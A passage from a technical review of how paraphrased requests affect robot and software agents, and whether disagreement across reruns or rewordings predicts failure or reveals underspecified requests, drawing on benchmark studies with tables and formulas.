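| π0.5 | Object | 67% | +1.0 |

Across twelve combinations of model and task set, paraphrases clearly hurt performance only where the language share was high. Some apparent robustness therefore comes from not using the instruction. The clearest example is OpenVLA-OFT, which performed steadily when fetching groceries, where its language share was 2%. On the Goal tasks, however, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 depended entirely on the instruction and still followed most rewordings, which is real robustness. Chance cannot explain OpenVLA's large losses, since repeating its original Spatial runs changed the result by only 2 points.

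If each paraphrase causes different errors, combining several might help. For single answers, a majority vote across wordings had recovered most of the accuracy GPT-4.1 lost to paraphrasing on school mathematics. Li and colleagues tried the equivalent for movements. At each step, the robot computed an action for each wording and carried out the one closest to all the others.

The difficulty is that paraphrases can share an error. Let the action under wording $k$ be the right action $a^*$ plus a consistent bias $b_k$ and independent random noise $\varepsilon_k$ that averages zero. Suppose the robot simply averaged the actions under $K$ wordings. If $\bar{b}$ is the average of the biases and $\sigma^2$ is the average squared size of the noise, then

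$$\text{expected squared error} = \|\bar{b}\|^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{K}.$$

Using more wordings shrinks the noise term, but it shrinks the bias term only if the biases cancel, and OpenVLA's mostly didn't. On the Spatial tasks, OpenVLA succeeded 85.6% of the time with the original instruction, 47.6% with one paraphrase and 53.2% with the consensus of three paraphrases. Adding the original instruction to those three raised the success rate to 68.8%, still well below the rate with the original alone.

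Retraining the model for about an hour on paraphrased instructions worked much better. The effect of a paraphrase went from −38.0 points to +2.0, while the same amount of training on the original wordings left it at −32.0. The language share stayed at 97%, so the retrained model had not become robust by ignoring the instructions.

### Counting the steps in a plan

The robot models above produce movements without writing out a plan. *MobiAgent* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares written plans from two systems. The paper's own system, also called MobiAgent, builds plans from a fixed catalogue of skills such as "move to" and "pick up", while RoboClaw describes each step freely. Both planners used GPT-5.4 and were given the same starting image and three wordings of each of four household tasks. The table shows how many steps each one planned.

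| Task | RoboClaw | Spread | MobiAgent | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn on a radio | 3, 2, 3 | 1 | 4, 4, 4 | 0 |
| Throw away three cans | 6, 12, 3 | 9 | 12, 12, 12 | 0 |
| Stack two boxes | 4, 2, 2 | 2 | 10, 9, 10 | 1 |
| Fetch two beers | 5, 4, 4 | 1 | 7, 7, 10 | 3 |

The average spread was 3.25 steps for RoboClaw and 1.00 for MobiAgent. Liu and colleagues conclude that MobiAgent's plans are more robust to paraphrase. The plans, which the paper prints in full, only partly support this conclusion.

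RoboClaw's plans for the cans range from 3 to 12 steps, but all put three cans in the bin. In the shortest plan, finding, lifting, carrying and dropping a can count as one step. Most of the variation in length therefore comes from how finely the planner divided the work. Liu and colleagues point out that this could still matter if each step goes to a separate controller designed for short, familiar commands.

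For the beer task, MobiAgent produced identical seven-step plans from two of the wordings, but those plans mention picking up only one bottle. MobiAgent plans again after every step, so it might have gone back for the second. The ten-step plan, which the paper treats as a redundant deviation, is the only one that explicitly fetches both bottles. In the nine-step plan for the boxes, the robot picks up the second box before putting down the first, although the planner's instructions require it to finish with one object before taking another.

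Each planner produced only one plan per wording, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of wording from variation between runs. The experiment also did not test whether the robot succeeded more often under some wordings than others. It usefully shows how a fixed set of skills makes plans look more alike, but it provides little evidence about whether the wording made any of them worse.

### Narrow training and general models

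The worst failures probably reflect narrow training. OpenVLA had learned each set of ten tasks from only ten sentences, and retraining it on varied wordings recovered most of the lost performance. Models such as GPT-5.4 have been trained on many names for everyday objects. In ALFWorld-Para, synonyms also lowered the general models' scores less than those of the best specialised agents. Mistral-Small-3-24B fell from 76.5% with the original names to 44.2%, whereas GiGPO-7B fell from 89.2% to 12.1%.

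Even so, Mistral's loss of 32 points is large, and the model had no special training on ALFWorld's templates. General training had reduced the problem but not removed it, at least at that size. The benchmark included no model above 24 billion parameters, so it can't show how much of the effect remains in the strongest models. BINDIntent added only 3.0 points to Mistral's overall score and slightly lowered its success when the object names were unchanged, which suggests that larger models need such help less.

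The kind of rewording that causes trouble may also differ. In *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, general models scored recordings of robots against reworded instructions. Changes in sentence structure or point of view usually changed their scores more than synonyms did. Models trained specifically to score robots were much steadier. The models in this study judged actions rather than choosing them, but the result is a reason not to assume that object names are every agent's main weakness.

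The difficulty of acting on a word while part of the environment is hidden seems more likely to carry over. Suppose a user tells a travel agent to pay with "my work card". The first screen of saved cards shows a "Corporate Visa", and the agent has not opened the second screen. Even a model that would immediately match the two names if it saw the full list must decide whether to open the second screen, ask the user or pay. A test that shows every card at the start would not reveal how the model makes that choice.

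## Whether inconsistent plans predict failure

If an agent's plan changes from run to run, the agent may be about to fail, and an operator could stop it before it spends any money. Most of the evidence comes from rerunning agents on the same wording, not from rewording their requests. The studies that use paraphrases to predict errors mostly involve models that answer questions without tools. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that research on uncertainty in language models still concentrates on single answers.

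### Ten runs of the same question

In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta gave 200 HotpotQA questions to agents built on four models. The agents could search for documents, fetch one or give a final answer. Each agent tried every question ten times, for a total of 8,000 runs. Mehta then counted the distinct sequences of actions each agent used.

All four agents answered correctly more often on questions where they used one or two sequences than on those where they used four or more.

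| Model | Correct, 1–2 sequences | Correct, 4 or more | AUROC | Best warning sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.5% | 41.2% | 0.78 | Number of sequences |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 82.3% | 64.7% | 0.71 | Spread of answers |
| GPT-5 | 85.9% | 53.1% | 0.69 | Spread of answers |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.4% | 60.3% | 0.62 | Spread of answers |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a warning score separates failures from successes. It is the probability that a randomly chosen failure has a higher score than a randomly chosen success, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The spread of answers is measured by their entropy, $H = -\sum_a p_a \log p_a$, where $p_a$ is the share of runs that gave answer $a$. Entropy is zero when all ten runs give the same answer.

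For three of the four models, disagreement about the answer predicted failure better than disagreement about the plan. The scores are slightly too high because Mehta chose the best sign for each model using the same 200 questions used to calculate the scores.

An AUROC of 0.62 means many false alarms. The precision and recall reported for Claude imply that the warning flagged 88 questions and caught 21 of 33 wrong answers, so about three in four alarms were false. Gemini's warning was much better. Of its 43 alarms, 31 were real errors, although it missed another 26.

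Hard questions could make agents both inconsistent and wrong, so Mehta grouped the questions by the four models' average accuracy. On the 132 easiest, the accuracy gap between consistent and inconsistent tasks shrank to 16.5 percentage points for Gemini, 11.2 for Llama and 6.8 for GPT-5. It disappeared for Claude, which got over 90% of these questions right in both groups. On the 32 questions of medium difficulty, the gap ranged from 6 to 34 points, but some groups contained only six questions.

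On the 36 hardest questions, three of the four models scored worse when they were consistent. This was partly due to the scoring, which marked "Pasek and Paul" wrong because the answer key had "Pasek & Paul". Under a more lenient rule based on shared words, scores were 9 to 16 points higher on the consistent tasks.

Difficulty therefore explains much of the association between inconsistent plans and failure, but probably not all of it. Controlling for difficulty may even remove some of the effect it is meant to isolate, because the measure of difficulty includes each model's own results.

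### Answering only when three runs agree

An operator could use this signal by running an agent three times and accepting its answer only if all three runs agree. With this rule, Claude's accuracy on the questions it answered was 87.8%, compared with 81.5% for a single run. Accuracy rose from 79.6% to 88.1% for GPT-5 and from 73.6% to 87.2% for Llama, but only from 72.2% to 73.4% for Gemini. The agents answered between 54% and 65% of the questions.

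These gains come from leaving questions unanswered. Out of 100 questions, a single run of Claude gets about 81 right and 19 wrong. With the three-run rule, it gets 54 right and 8 wrong and leaves 38 unanswered, so it avoids 11 errors but gives up 27 correct answers. That is worthwhile if a wrong answer does more than about two and a half times as much harm as a right answer does good, which might well be true of buying a non-refundable ticket for the wrong week.

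Taking the majority answer of the three runs helped much less, adding 0.1 to 2.0 points. Mehta suggests that an early wrong action commits an agent to a bad course, so several runs end in the same mistake.

Errors that recur in this way limit what comparing reruns can catch. Mehta calls a task consistently wrong if the agent used at most two different sequences of actions across its runs and its most common answer was wrong. Such tasks made up 61% of Claude's errors but only 25% of Llama's. An operator who trusted Claude whenever its plan was consistent would therefore miss most of its mistakes.

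The consistently wrong tasks are not quite the hard ceiling on filtering that Mehta describes, because they are defined by actions while the filter compares answers. Only 13 of Claude's 33 errors fell outside this group, yet the filter caught 21, so at least eight of those must have come from tasks where the plan was steady and the answers varied. Some of the remaining "errors" were probably correct answers that the scoring rejected.

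### Which tools, and in what order

Yagubyan's 19 tasks were closer to office work, such as looking up a contact and sending an email. Across 1,140 runs by six models, agreement between runs averaged 0.87 for the order of tools and 0.69 for their arguments. Model-task pairs with the steadiest tool order succeeded 90.2% of the time, and the rest 61.2%. Agreement in arguments was not significantly related to success, and Yagubyan calls variation in arguments benign.

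The way Yagubyan scored success weakens this conclusion. A run counted as correct only if the agent called every required tool. For example, one task was to find Alice's email address and send her a message, which required a contact look-up and an email. If an agent skips the look-up in half its runs, its tool sequences disagree and half its runs fail, so the same omission lowers both consistency and success. Some of the correlation between them therefore comes from the scoring method.

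The finding about arguments is also uncertain. The correlation with success was 0.12, and with 114 combinations of model and task, the 95% interval runs from about −0.07 to 0.30. The top of that interval is close to the 0.32 correlation for tool order, so variation in arguments could matter nearly as much. Some of this variation is clearly harmless, such as "Alice" and "alice" in a search that ignores capitals, but a booking with the wrong date also differs from the correct one only in its arguments.

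Agents were less consistent on ambiguous requests such as "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow." Agreement in arguments was 0.52 on these tasks, compared with 0.72 on the others, and agreement in tool order was 0.79, compared with 0.89. Variation on these tasks need not mean failure. Several approaches to the meetings request would be reasonable, so any call that listed calendar events satisfied the tool requirement.

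In *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, Bouchard and Chauhan (2026) ran a broader test with five models and 478 tasks in which an agent deals with a user over several turns, including airline and retail tasks from a newer version of τ-bench. They ran each task once at temperature zero and three more times with some randomness, then tested whether agreement among the runs predicted success in the first. The benchmarks scored success mainly on the resulting state, the replies and certain required actions.

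Agreement between runs was often a better predictor of failure than the model's token probabilities or its assessment of its own work. Two measures of agreement usually did best. One had another language model judge whether two runs had reached the same outcome, and the other compared the sets of tools used, ignoring order and repetition. Edit distance, which accounts for order, usually ranked lower. Missing or unnecessary tools may therefore be a better warning of failure than tools in an unusual order, and may explain much of what Yagubyan found.

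No method worked well for every model and kind of task, and AUROCs typically had a margin of error of ±0.10. In Mehta's study, asking a model to rate its confidence after each run gave AUROCs of only 0.48 to 0.55, but Bouchard and Chauhan found self-assessment the best low-compute method in most settings. They showed the model a transcript of the run along with the tool descriptions and any rules it had to follow, which may have helped.

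### Straying from the usual path

*Capable but Unreliable* (Lee, 2026) compared an agent's runs with what successful agents usually do, rather than with the agent's other runs. Lee used data from Toolathlon, where 22 models each tried 108 tasks three times. For each task, Lee listed the tools that appeared in more than half of the successful runs by other companies' models. A run's adherence is the number of tools it shares with that list, divided by the number of tools that appear in either the run or the list.

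Lee focused on 488 combinations of model and task that had at least one success and one failure, which holds the model and the difficulty of the task constant. Adherence was 0.060 higher on average in the successful runs (95% interval 0.043 to 0.077), and Lee estimates that a difference of this size goes with a chance of success 5.3 percentage points higher. However, a successful run adhered more closely than the failed ones in only about 60% of cases.

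Lee argues that straying from the path causes failure. The argument holds only if the random choices in a run are unrelated to whether that run would have succeeded anyway. Independent sampling makes the runs comparable at the start, but it doesn't establish that adherence to the path caused the later difference in outcomes. An agent might misread a file, stray from the path by calling extra tools to recover, and fail because of the misreading. Lee acknowledges that some unobserved factor could affect both adherence and success.

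In some cases, low adherence may only reflect the failure itself. One task required an agent to fetch some data and write a file. The usual tools were for fetching data, writing files and declaring the job done. After it went astray, the failed run shown in the paper made 32 further calls to tools outside this list, and it stopped without writing the file. Not calling the file-writing tool lowered the run's adherence, and it also meant the run failed, because the task required a file.

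Lee estimates that restarting the least adherent third of runs three-quarters of the way through would raise their success rate from 44.9% to 53.7%. Nobody has tried this, and the estimate assumes that a restarted run would follow the usual path as closely as a successful run does. An ordinary fresh run on these mixed tasks would succeed about 49% of the time, so roughly half of the predicted gain might come from trying again, even if that assumption is wrong. Restarting would also discard the 44.9% of these runs that would have succeeded.

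### How early a warning can come

Yagubyan recommends that operators check only the first two tool calls, because 60% of first differences between runs occurred there. Mehta tested whether agreement at the second step predicted a correct answer and found AUROCs of 0.60 for Claude and 0.58 for Gemini, but 0.50 for GPT-5 and 0.49 for Llama, which are no better than guessing.

The two findings are compatible because runs can diverge early even if the divergence is unrelated to success. Yagubyan did not test whether early divergence predicts failure, and the runs were short, averaging only two or three calls. One of Mehta's results does support early monitoring. Llama was right on 71.7% of the questions where its runs diverged by the second step and on 85.8% of the others, though this gap is hard to reconcile with its AUROC of 0.49.

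There is little evidence to support early monitoring on longer tasks. In Lee's data, successful and failed runs did not differ reliably in adherence during the first half, and runs that began with an unusual tool succeeded as often as would be expected by chance. *Last Step Matters* (2026) tested three kinds of uncertainty signal on long research tasks. It found that signals from the middle of a run had limited value for predicting failure and that confidence at the final step predicted it better.

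This need not conflict with the traces that Wang, Wen and colleagues made of failed runs. The decisive fault in those runs typically occurred 18% of the way through, but a fault can exist long before a monitor can detect it, particularly if the monitor checks only tool names.

*Last Step Matters* recommends waiting until the agent has finished and retrying if its final confidence is low. That suits research, but a travel-booking agent may have bought the ticket by then. Mehta's statistics also assume that runs are independent, which is false when one run changes a database that a later run reads. Booking runs therefore have to be compared before any of them calls `confirm_booking`.

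### A filter for single tool calls

Broecker, del Rosario and colleagues (2026), in *The "I Don't Know" Filter*, made this kind of comparison before a tool call takes effect. Their agent generates the same call between two and five times. A small classifier measures how much the versions differ and decides whether to let the call through or answer "I don't know". They scored the result as

$$\mathrm{IDKS} = \frac{C - I}{N},$$

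where $C$ is the number of correct calls, $I$ the number of incorrect ones and $N$ the total. An abstention adds nothing to either count, so an agent that always abstains scores 0.

The tests covered three models with roughly 3 to 4 billion parameters. Across eight test sets, Llama 3.2 3B averaged 0.36 without a filter, 0.43 with a filter that used only the text of the calls, and 0.48 with one that also used token probabilities and the model's internal states. On calls to Java functions, the text-only filter raised the score from −0.10 to 0.05, which is barely better than never making a call.

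Part of this success again comes from the scoring. Broecker and colleagues counted a group of repeated calls as correct only if every call in it was correct. If two calls name different cities, usually at least one is wrong and the whole group fails. The training data also reused functions and expected calls from four of the eight test sets, although with new questions. The filter still helped on the other four, but the gain from text alone on one of them was only 0.017.

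The filter could block a good call because the model had written a formula as $3x^2$ in one version and `3*x^2` in another. It also let through a consistent error, in which the agent had to average a list of decimal numbers but produced a call for whole numbers all five times.

Comparing different models can expose some of these steady errors. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) combined a model's agreement with itself and its agreement with other models. On SimpleQA, this raised the AUROC from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The method can't help when all the models make the same mistake, and the test covered short answers, not plans.

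### What rewording could add

Rewording is another way to disturb a steady error. Let $y$ be 1 if an agent books NY204 and 0 if it books something else, and let $w$ be a wording chosen at random from a set of paraphrases. The variation in $y$ then has two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(y) = \mathbb{E}_w\big[\mathrm{Var}(y \mid w)\big] + \mathrm{Var}_w\big(\mathbb{E}[y \mid w]\big).$$

The first term is the average variation between reruns of one wording. The second is the variation between wordings, which reruns of a single wording can't measure. If the wording alone determines the flight, all the variation is in the second term.

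Variation warns of failure only if it is greater when the agent is wrong than when it is right, so more variation does not automatically make a better warning. In AgentDiff, rewording changed one model's written thoughts but hardly changed its answers, so a warning based on changes in its thoughts would often have been false.

*When Stability Fails* (Riasat, 2026) shows how different the results of rerunning and rewording a prompt can be. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 had to choose genes from a table of gene statistics without using tools. Riasat ran each prompt ten times at temperature zero, and each model nearly always repeated its selection.

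GPT-5.2, Claude and Gemini were each given two prompts requesting the 20 most promising genes out of 127. GPT-5.2's two lists shared 17 genes, Claude's shared all 20, and Gemini's shared only three. Rerunning either prompt alone would not have shown that Gemini's choice depended on which prompt it received.

The two prompts are not true paraphrases, although Riasat calls them semantically equivalent. One asked the models to weigh the size of a gene's effect together with the statistical evidence. The other told them to rank mainly by effect size and to use the statistical evidence only for ties. A careful analyst might well produce different lists from these prompts, so Gemini may simply have followed its instructions. Claude's perfect agreement is not clearly a good sign, because in another ranking task it returned 20 gene names per run that were not in the table.

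The study gives better evidence that stable answers can be wrong. One prompt asked for every gene whose adjusted p-value (a measure of statistical evidence) lay between 0.05 and 0.10. There were 35, and a simple filter would have found them all. Gemini's list had all 35 but also about 90 others, GPT-5.2's only partly matched the correct set, and Claude's had none of the 35. The models ran at temperature zero, so their stability was mostly to be expected and was not good evidence of accuracy.

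### Uncertainty estimated from paraphrases

Researchers have used paraphrases to estimate a model's uncertainty since at least 2024, when Gao, Zhang and colleagues published *SPUQ*. The paper starts from the observation that a confidently wrong model tends to repeat its answer when rerun. In one example, GPT-3 was asked whether Jay-Z would turn 60 before Kendrick Lamar. It answered "No" with a likelihood of 92%, although Jay-Z is older. Over four rewordings of the question, it answered "Yes" twice and "No" twice, which reduced the estimated confidence to about 50%.

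In its most common form, the method compares the original answer $y_0$ with the answer $y_i$ to each reworded question $x_i$:

$$c = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k} s(y_0, y_i)\, s(x_0, x_i)}{\sum_{i=1}^{k} s(x_0, x_i)},$$

where $s$ measures the similarity of two texts and $x_0$ is the original question. Rewordings that stray far from the original count for less, which limits the damage from bad paraphrases, though not from small edits that change the meaning.

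Gao and colleagues report that SPUQ halved the average calibration error, the gap between confidence scores and how often the model is right. They attribute the gain over ordinary resampling mainly to changing the input, but SPUQ also changed the temperature, and higher temperatures improved calibration too. A method with lower calibration error may also be no better at picking out wrong answers, because lowering every score would reduce an overconfident model's calibration error without changing the order of the scores.

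*Just rephrase it!* (2024) measures how well rewording a question helps pick out wrong answers. In most cases, asking reworded versions improved AUROC by 10–40% over a naive baseline. For Llama 2 13B, that baseline had an AUROC of 0.5, which is chance level, so beating it shows that rewording gives some information about errors, but not that it gives more than rerunning the same question. Using the reworded questions also typically lowered accuracy by 5–10%.

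*A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) directly compared resampling with rewording, using four models, including GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, and three sets of questions. Each method could use five answers. Resampling methods took all five from the original question, while SPUQ used the original and four rewordings. The resampling method most like SPUQ is Semantic Embedding Uncertainty (SEU), since both compare answers by the similarity of their embeddings. The table gives AUROCs averaged over the four models.

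| Questions | SPUQ (reworded) | SEU (rerun) |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| HotpotQA (several facts combined) | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| CoQA (questions within a conversation) | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Average | 0.776 | 0.765 |

Rewording helped slightly on two sets and hurt on the third. A question in a conversation may be only a word or two long and depend on what came before, which could make it harder to reword without changing its meaning. The average advantage was only about 0.01, and other resampling methods did a little better than SPUQ. The best scored 0.783 by checking whether answers contradicted each other instead of comparing their embeddings. Inverse-Entropy, the other method that used rewordings, averaged 0.756, below every resampling method in the test.

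For single answers, five rewordings predict errors about as well as five reruns. This is evidence that disagreement between rewordings is a useful warning of error, but it gives little reason to expect a much better warning than reruns provide. Combining rewordings with a check for contradictions might work better than either alone, though Wang and Zhang did not test that combination.

Inconsistency across paraphrases could predict failure better or worse in agents. A reworded request might start a different search and expose an error that the agent repeats whenever the original request is rerun, but it might also cause many harmless changes in the plan, which would add false alarms. None of these studies rewords an agent's request and then checks whether differences in its plan predict failure. In code generation, *When Uncertainty Isn't Enough* (2026) ran a model once under each of several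 equivalent system prompts at a temperature of 0.9. The resulting variation mixes the effects of wording and chance, as the paper acknowledges.

*Graph-based Confidence Calibration for Large Language Models* (2024) describes a better design for single answers, in which a fixed number of samples is split equally among several rewordings. A tester could adapt it to agents by comparing three ways to allocate 12 runs per task: twelve runs of one wording, four runs of each of three wordings, or one run of each of twelve wordings. Comparing the AUROCs would show whether rewording predicts failure better than rerunning alone, provided the tester judges success by the end state and not by the tools the agent used.

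## Whether inconsistent plans reveal a misread or underspecified request

An agent whose plans vary could ask the user a question before it acts, which is usually less trouble than doing the wrong thing. But asking helps only if the plans vary because the request is unclear, and they can vary for other reasons.

### Three reasons for a different plan

Sometimes several plans are equally good. To answer "When does my flight leave?", an agent can open the itinerary or search the user's email for the confirmation, and it finds the same time either way. *DistDebug-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that diagnose faults in distributed software, compared the first five commands in three runs on each of 120 bugs. It counted even a different flag or order as a divergence, although such differences are often harmless. Opening a different source file first mattered more, because that file could determine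 which explanation the agent later tried to justify.

An agent can also misread one of the wordings. Most people would take "Cancel all my meetings but the one with Dana" and "Keep the meeting with Dana and cancel the rest" to mean the same thing. If the agent cancels Dana's meeting only when it gets the "all but" version, it has misread that version. The household agents that passed over a book when the user asked for a novel had a similar problem.

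Inconsistent plans may also mean that the request left a choice open. "Clean up my inbox" could mean archiving old messages, deleting promotional ones or sorting everything into folders. An agent that archives in one run and deletes in the next may have understood the words both times. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) defines underspecification as leaving out essential requirements, so that several valid but inconsistent behaviours remain possible.

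Let $R$ be the set of reasonable readings of a request, and let $A_r(s)$ be the end states acceptable under reading $r$ in situation $s$. A result that lies in $A_r(s)$ for every $r$ in $R$ is acceptable whatever the user meant. If it lies in some of these sets but not others, whether it is acceptable depends on a choice the user left open. If it lies in none, the agent has misread the request or carried it out badly.

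Counting different answers isn't enough to show whether a question is ambiguous. In *Diversity is Not Ambiguity*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) call a question ambiguous only if its valid answers can't all be true under one interpretation. In their examples, "What is the capital of Georgia?" is ambiguous because the answers Tbilisi and Atlanta conflict, while "Where is the Colosseum?" is clear because the answers Rome, Italy and Europe are compatible. By this criterion, 206 questions that earlier methods had flagged as ambiguous were clear.

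For actions, the criterion should instead be whether the user would reject one of the results. A user who wants one ticket can't use both NY204 and NY310, even if either would do.

### From varied plans to an unclear request

The inference from varied plans to an underspecified request rests on three premises:

1. If a request leaves a choice open, the agent will settle it differently in different runs.
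2. If the request is clear, the runs will agree.
3. The comparison between runs picks up differences in that choice and ignores irrelevant ones.

*ClarifyGPT* (2023) applies this reasoning to programming by generating several programs from one description, running them on the same inputs and asking the user a question if the outputs differ. *Automated Repair of Ambiguous Problem Descriptions for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2025) expresses the rule mathematically, defining a description as ambiguous if the entropy of the programs' behaviour is above zero.

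A threshold of zero is strict because clear requests also produce some variation. If an agent makes a random slip in 5% of its runs, the chance of at least one slip in ten runs is $1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 40\%$, and the agent would then ask the user a needless question. Comparing end states instead of the steps taken prevents false alarms caused by harmless differences in those steps, but not those caused by slips.

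A tester who compares only an agent's tool names can also miss a real difference, just as a test suite can miss the difference between two readings of a task. Mitsui (2026), in *Pinning Decisions Before Failure*, built 40 programming tasks, each with one choice deliberately left open, and had three models write 600 test suites for them. In 42.7% of the suites, no test could distinguish the two readings.

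The most serious problem is that an agent may fill a gap with the same unwarranted assumption every time. *ClarEval* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, gives the example of an agent that takes "clean up" to mean dropping missing values from a dataset. Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, measured how often this happens. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B programming tasks from three benchmarks, along with ambiguous or incomplete versions and, for one benchmark, contradictory ones. Each model wrote ten programs per task at a temperature of 0.8.

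Variation increased on average to 2.79 times its level on the original tasks. But on 50–73% of the altered tasks from MBPP, a set of short Python problems, all ten programs behaved identically in the tests. On 23–55% of those tasks, depending on the model and the type of alteration, all ten programs agreed and were wrong. One original MBPP task is to find the largest value in a list that mixes numbers and text. Claude consistently returned the largest number, but the hidden tests required the largest integer.

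"Wrong" here means that a program failed the original benchmark's tests. When the description omits a requirement, such a program may still be a reasonable interpretation of what remains. But it doesn't help a user who wanted something else, and that user can't discover the problem by comparing ten programs that all match.

More runs help only slowly. If the chance of seeing a second reading in any one run is $\epsilon$, the number of runs needed to see it at least once with probability $1 - \delta$ is

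$$k = \frac{\log \delta}{\log(1 - \epsilon)}.$$

At 95% confidence, ten identical results rule out only readings that would appear in more than about 26% of runs. Lowering that threshold to 1% takes about 300 runs, which Richter and Papadakis estimate would cost over $391 for the 378 MBPP tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Models can also guess consistently and correctly what a request leaves out. Yang, Shi and colleagues listed 60 plausible requirements for three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. Each prompt stated half of the requirements for its task. In 41.1% of cases, the models satisfied an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. They were better at guessing formatting requirements (70.7%) than conditional ones (22.9%), such as a warning about the weather.

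These guesses were fragile, however. When a requirement was unstated, how often a model met it varied more than twice as much between prompts than when it was stated. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o was 48% less likely than the May version to produce text that was easy to skim. The prompts in this study contained different sets of requirements, so they were not paraphrases, but the results show that a model's assumption can look stable across reruns and still change when a developer edits another part of the prompt or updates the model.

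### Telling the causes apart

A tester can rerun each wording, add a detail to the request, and ask people what they think the request means. The table lists the expected result of each check.

| Cause | Rerun each wording | Add a detail | Ask people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally good routes | Routes vary, but all results are acceptable | Routes still vary | They accept every result |
| Misreading | One wording tends to give a wrong result | Restating the point corrects it | They agree with each other but not with the agent |
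| Open choice | Results may vary or stay the same | Results follow the detail | They disagree about what the user wants |

Rerunning the agent on each wording shows whether its plans differ by more than chance, but not why they differ. An agent that always archives after "clean up my inbox" and always deletes after "clear out my inbox" might be misreading one of the requests. Or the request might not specify what to do with the emails, and the agent might be choosing based on the verb.

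Adding a detail clarifies a request only if it keeps the original task. *What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov and colleagues, 2026) uses the question "Who voiced the snake in The Jungle Book?" The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 one. A valid clarification must lead to exactly one answer, and that answer must also be valid for the original question. Naming the film meets both conditions. "Who voiced Mowgli in the 1967 film?" is clear but fails the second condition because it asks about a different character.

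A tester can't conclude that a valid detail matters to the user just because adding it makes the agent's plans more consistent. If the user adds "on NY204", the agent will stop alternating between two flights because the detail determines its choice, but the user may have been happy with either.

People can supply that missing information. They should see the request and the situation but not the agent's plans, which might suggest readings they would not have thought of. Asking them what they think the request means is also better than asking whether they would seek clarification. *Asking the Right Question at the Right Time* (2024) compared a model's uncertainty in a drawing game with the moments when human players asked for clarification, and concluded that human decisions to ask may not be the best guide to when a model should. If everyone agrees on what the request means, that establishes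 only its usual meaning, and a particular user may have meant something else.

Mitsui creates disagreement deliberately instead of waiting for runs to disagree. A model names a choice that the request leaves open and writes two programs that differ only on that choice. Mitsui keeps a candidate input only if the programs give different results on it, and a person then picks the right result. In tests with two models, this produced a distinguishing input for 92.5% of the tasks and identified the intended choice in 85% with one model and 90% with the other. An email agent could do something similar by preparing one plan that archives and one that deletes, then showing the user what each would do to a particular newsletter.

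Deciding which choices to raise is harder. When Mitsui had a model review the requirements for open points, all 30 reviews included the one deliberately left open. But the median review listed seven points, and only 17.3% of the points concerned that choice. A user who had to settle all seven before every task would soon stop using the agent.

### Dividing uncertainty by clarifying the request

Hou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, turned the test of adding details into a measurement. One model writes several clarifications $C$ of a request $X$, and another responds to each clarified version. Combining the responses gives a distribution over outputs $Y$, whose entropy has two parts:

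$$H(Y \mid X) = \underbrace{I(Y; C \mid X)}_{\text{due to ambiguity}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{C}\big[H(Y \mid X, C)\big]}_{\text{left after clarification}}.$$

The ambiguity term is the mutual information between the output and the clarification, which measures how much the choice of clarification affects the output. The other term is the entropy of the output given a clarification, averaged over the clarifications.

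Suppose "clean up my inbox" has two equally likely readings, and the agent always archives under one and always deletes under the other. The total entropy is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\tfrac{1}{2} - \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\tfrac{1}{2} = 1 \text{ bit}.$$

Once the request is clear, the agent's action is certain, so the average entropy within the clarified versions is zero and the full 1 bit comes from ambiguity. If the agent follows each clarification only 90% of the time, the total is still 1 bit, but 0.47 bits remain after clarification and 0.53 come from ambiguity.

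Now suppose an agent is equally likely to book flight NY204 or NY310, and the clarifications specify a window or an aisle seat. If both flights have both kinds of seat, the agent is still equally likely to book either flight after each clarification. The total uncertainty is again 1 bit, but none of it comes from differences between these clarifications. Hou and colleagues treat the uncertainty that remains after clarification as a rough estimate of the model's lack of knowledge. For an agent, it also includes variation from harmless choices between equally good options.

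This method can detect an open choice that reruns miss. If the agent archives every time it is given "clean up my inbox", the entropy across reruns is zero. But the total in the formula comes from the clarified versions, so an agent that deletes when told to delete still produces a full bit of ambiguity. For this to work, the clarifying model must include deletion among the readings and give each reading a sensible weight. If it adds a reading that no user would intend, the method will report ambiguity in a clear request.

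Hou and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 on 200 AmbigQA questions that human annotators had labeled as ambiguous or clear. The ambiguity term separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.72, while the entropy of repeated answers to the original question had an AUROC of 0.55, barely better than chance. Using the dataset's own clarifications raised the ambiguity term's AUROC to 0.90, so much of the remaining error came from poor clarifications. Estimated ambiguity also fell, as expected, after the questions were clarified.

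The readings available to a model also depend on its knowledge. If it has information about only one *Jungle Book* film, its answers can't alternate between two, however many times it is asked. Tang and colleagues therefore have a model list possible answers, write a clarified question for each and answer those questions. They keep an answer only if the model reliably gives it again in response to its clarified question. This method recovered the set of answers better than the other methods tested in 7 of 12 combinations of model and dataset.

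An agent may learn only partway through a task that a request is ambiguous. "Email Alex the report" seems clear until the contact search returns two people called Alex, so a check before the first tool call would miss the problem. Neither Hou and colleagues nor Tang and colleagues tested plans with several tool calls.

### When agents ask

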